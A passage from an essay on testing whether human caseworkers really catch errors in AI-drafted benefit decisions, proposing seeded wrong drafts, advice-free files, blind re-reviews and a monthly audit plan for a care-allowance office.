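Records of real activity can also give a misleading picture of how well a reviewer judges. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They ran checks and felt confident, but the checks were generic and they missed defects that produced no visible failure. Their logs would still have shown plenty of activity. In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to record what a reviewer considered as well as what she did. This is better, but she can copy her reasons from the draft.

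Logs are most useful when combined with seeded errors. When a caseworker misses the seeded wrong date, the log shows whether she opened the nurse's report before deciding. If she didn't, she may need more time or a question that directs her to the report. If she did and still approved the refusal, she may have skimmed the sentence, failed to see why January mattered, or trusted the model over the nurse. The office has to ask her which.

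### Independence and skill

A reviewer can miss errors because she follows the model or because she would have made the same mistakes herself. Suppose two caseworkers take the simulation and get these results:

| | Right with no draft | Right with a wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| First caseworker | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Second caseworker | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Both caseworkers catch half of the wrong drafts, so they would score the same on a seeding test. But the first caseworker's accuracy drops 40 percentage points when she sees a wrong draft, while the second's drops only five. With so few files, the first figure could be off by about 26 points and the second by 31. The first caseworker can do the job and might do it well if she recorded her own answer before seeing the draft. That would hardly help the second, who needs training in the rules or simpler cases.

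Research on face matching shows that people can differ greatly in skill. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgements of how similar faces look with those of six facial-recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition, and their ability varied widely (CU Boulder Today, *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, 2026). Dobolyi concludes that a reviewer, like an AI model, needs "a measure of how good a person is". Skill can also vary with the case, since the factors that affect accuracy include the race of the viewer and the race of the face (Mendoza College of Business).

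The people with the highest scores also made the judgements closest to the algorithms'. An office that treated frequent agreement as a sign of deference could therefore suspect its best reviewers. The study measured judgements of similarity and didn't test whether anyone could catch an algorithm's mistakes, so it can't show that skilled people make better reviewers. But it does show why an office needs to know how people perform without advice before interpreting how often they agree with the advice.

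Lack of authority can look like lack of independence too. If a caseworker catches 80% of wrong drafts in a simulation but only 40% of comparable ones planted in her real work, her skill is unlikely to be the problem. She may have too little time, or she may have learned, as the Polish advisers did, that her manager dislikes overrides. Data Protection Report (2019) summarises UK guidance that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system.

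### An audit plan for the care-allowance office

Suppose the office has ten caseworkers, each of whom reads 15 files a day, or about 3,000 a month between them. It starts with the 60-file simulation, which gives it 200 decisions in each condition and a first estimate of everyone's unaided accuracy. After that, it runs three tests every month:

- 30 seeded errors, three for each caseworker, mixed with drafts that the office already knows to be right
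- 60 advice-free files
- 60 blind re-reviews, half of them from cases where the caseworker followed the model and half from cases where she didn't.

At 20 minutes a file, the seeds take 10 hours and the re-reviews take 20. Writing up the advice-free files might add 10 more. Together these are about 4% of the 1,000 hours that the caseworkers spend on files, not counting the time to prepare the seeds and the known-correct drafts. Each caseworker sees 36 seeds a year, which is just enough to distinguish someone who catches half of the errors from someone who catches 80%.

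The content of the tests depends on where the model is placed:

| Arrangement | What the office plants | What it compares with | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-then-approve | Wrong drafts, including some that are wrong only because they leave something out | Files with no draft | Catch rate, false-override rate and the gap in agreement |
| First opinion | Wrong proposed outcomes | Files with no proposal | The same, plus how often her reasons repeat the model's wording |
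| Second reader | Wrong second opinions on files where her locked answer is right | Her locked answers, and some files where she knows that no second opinion will follow | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance |
| Flagging-only | False flags on right decisions, and silence on wrong ones | Random days when she knows that the check is off | Her error rate before the check runs, with and without the tool |

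Draft-then-approve needs the most testing, because its ordinary records don't include an answer the reviewer gave before seeing the draft. With a second reader, the locked answers provide most of the data, and the re-reviews provide the correct answers to compare them with. The office should still include some files without a second opinion, in case caseworkers answer less carefully when they expect one. With flagging-only, the office can withhold a flag only if the software holds the letter until someone corrects the error.

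Before it sees any results, the office should decide what would make it change the arrangement. One sensible trigger is a catch rate whose interval extends below the minimum at which review reduces errors, which was 38% in the example. Until the tests have ruled out a rate that low, the office could follow the EDPS recommendation to treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The office should also update the seeds whenever it changes its model.
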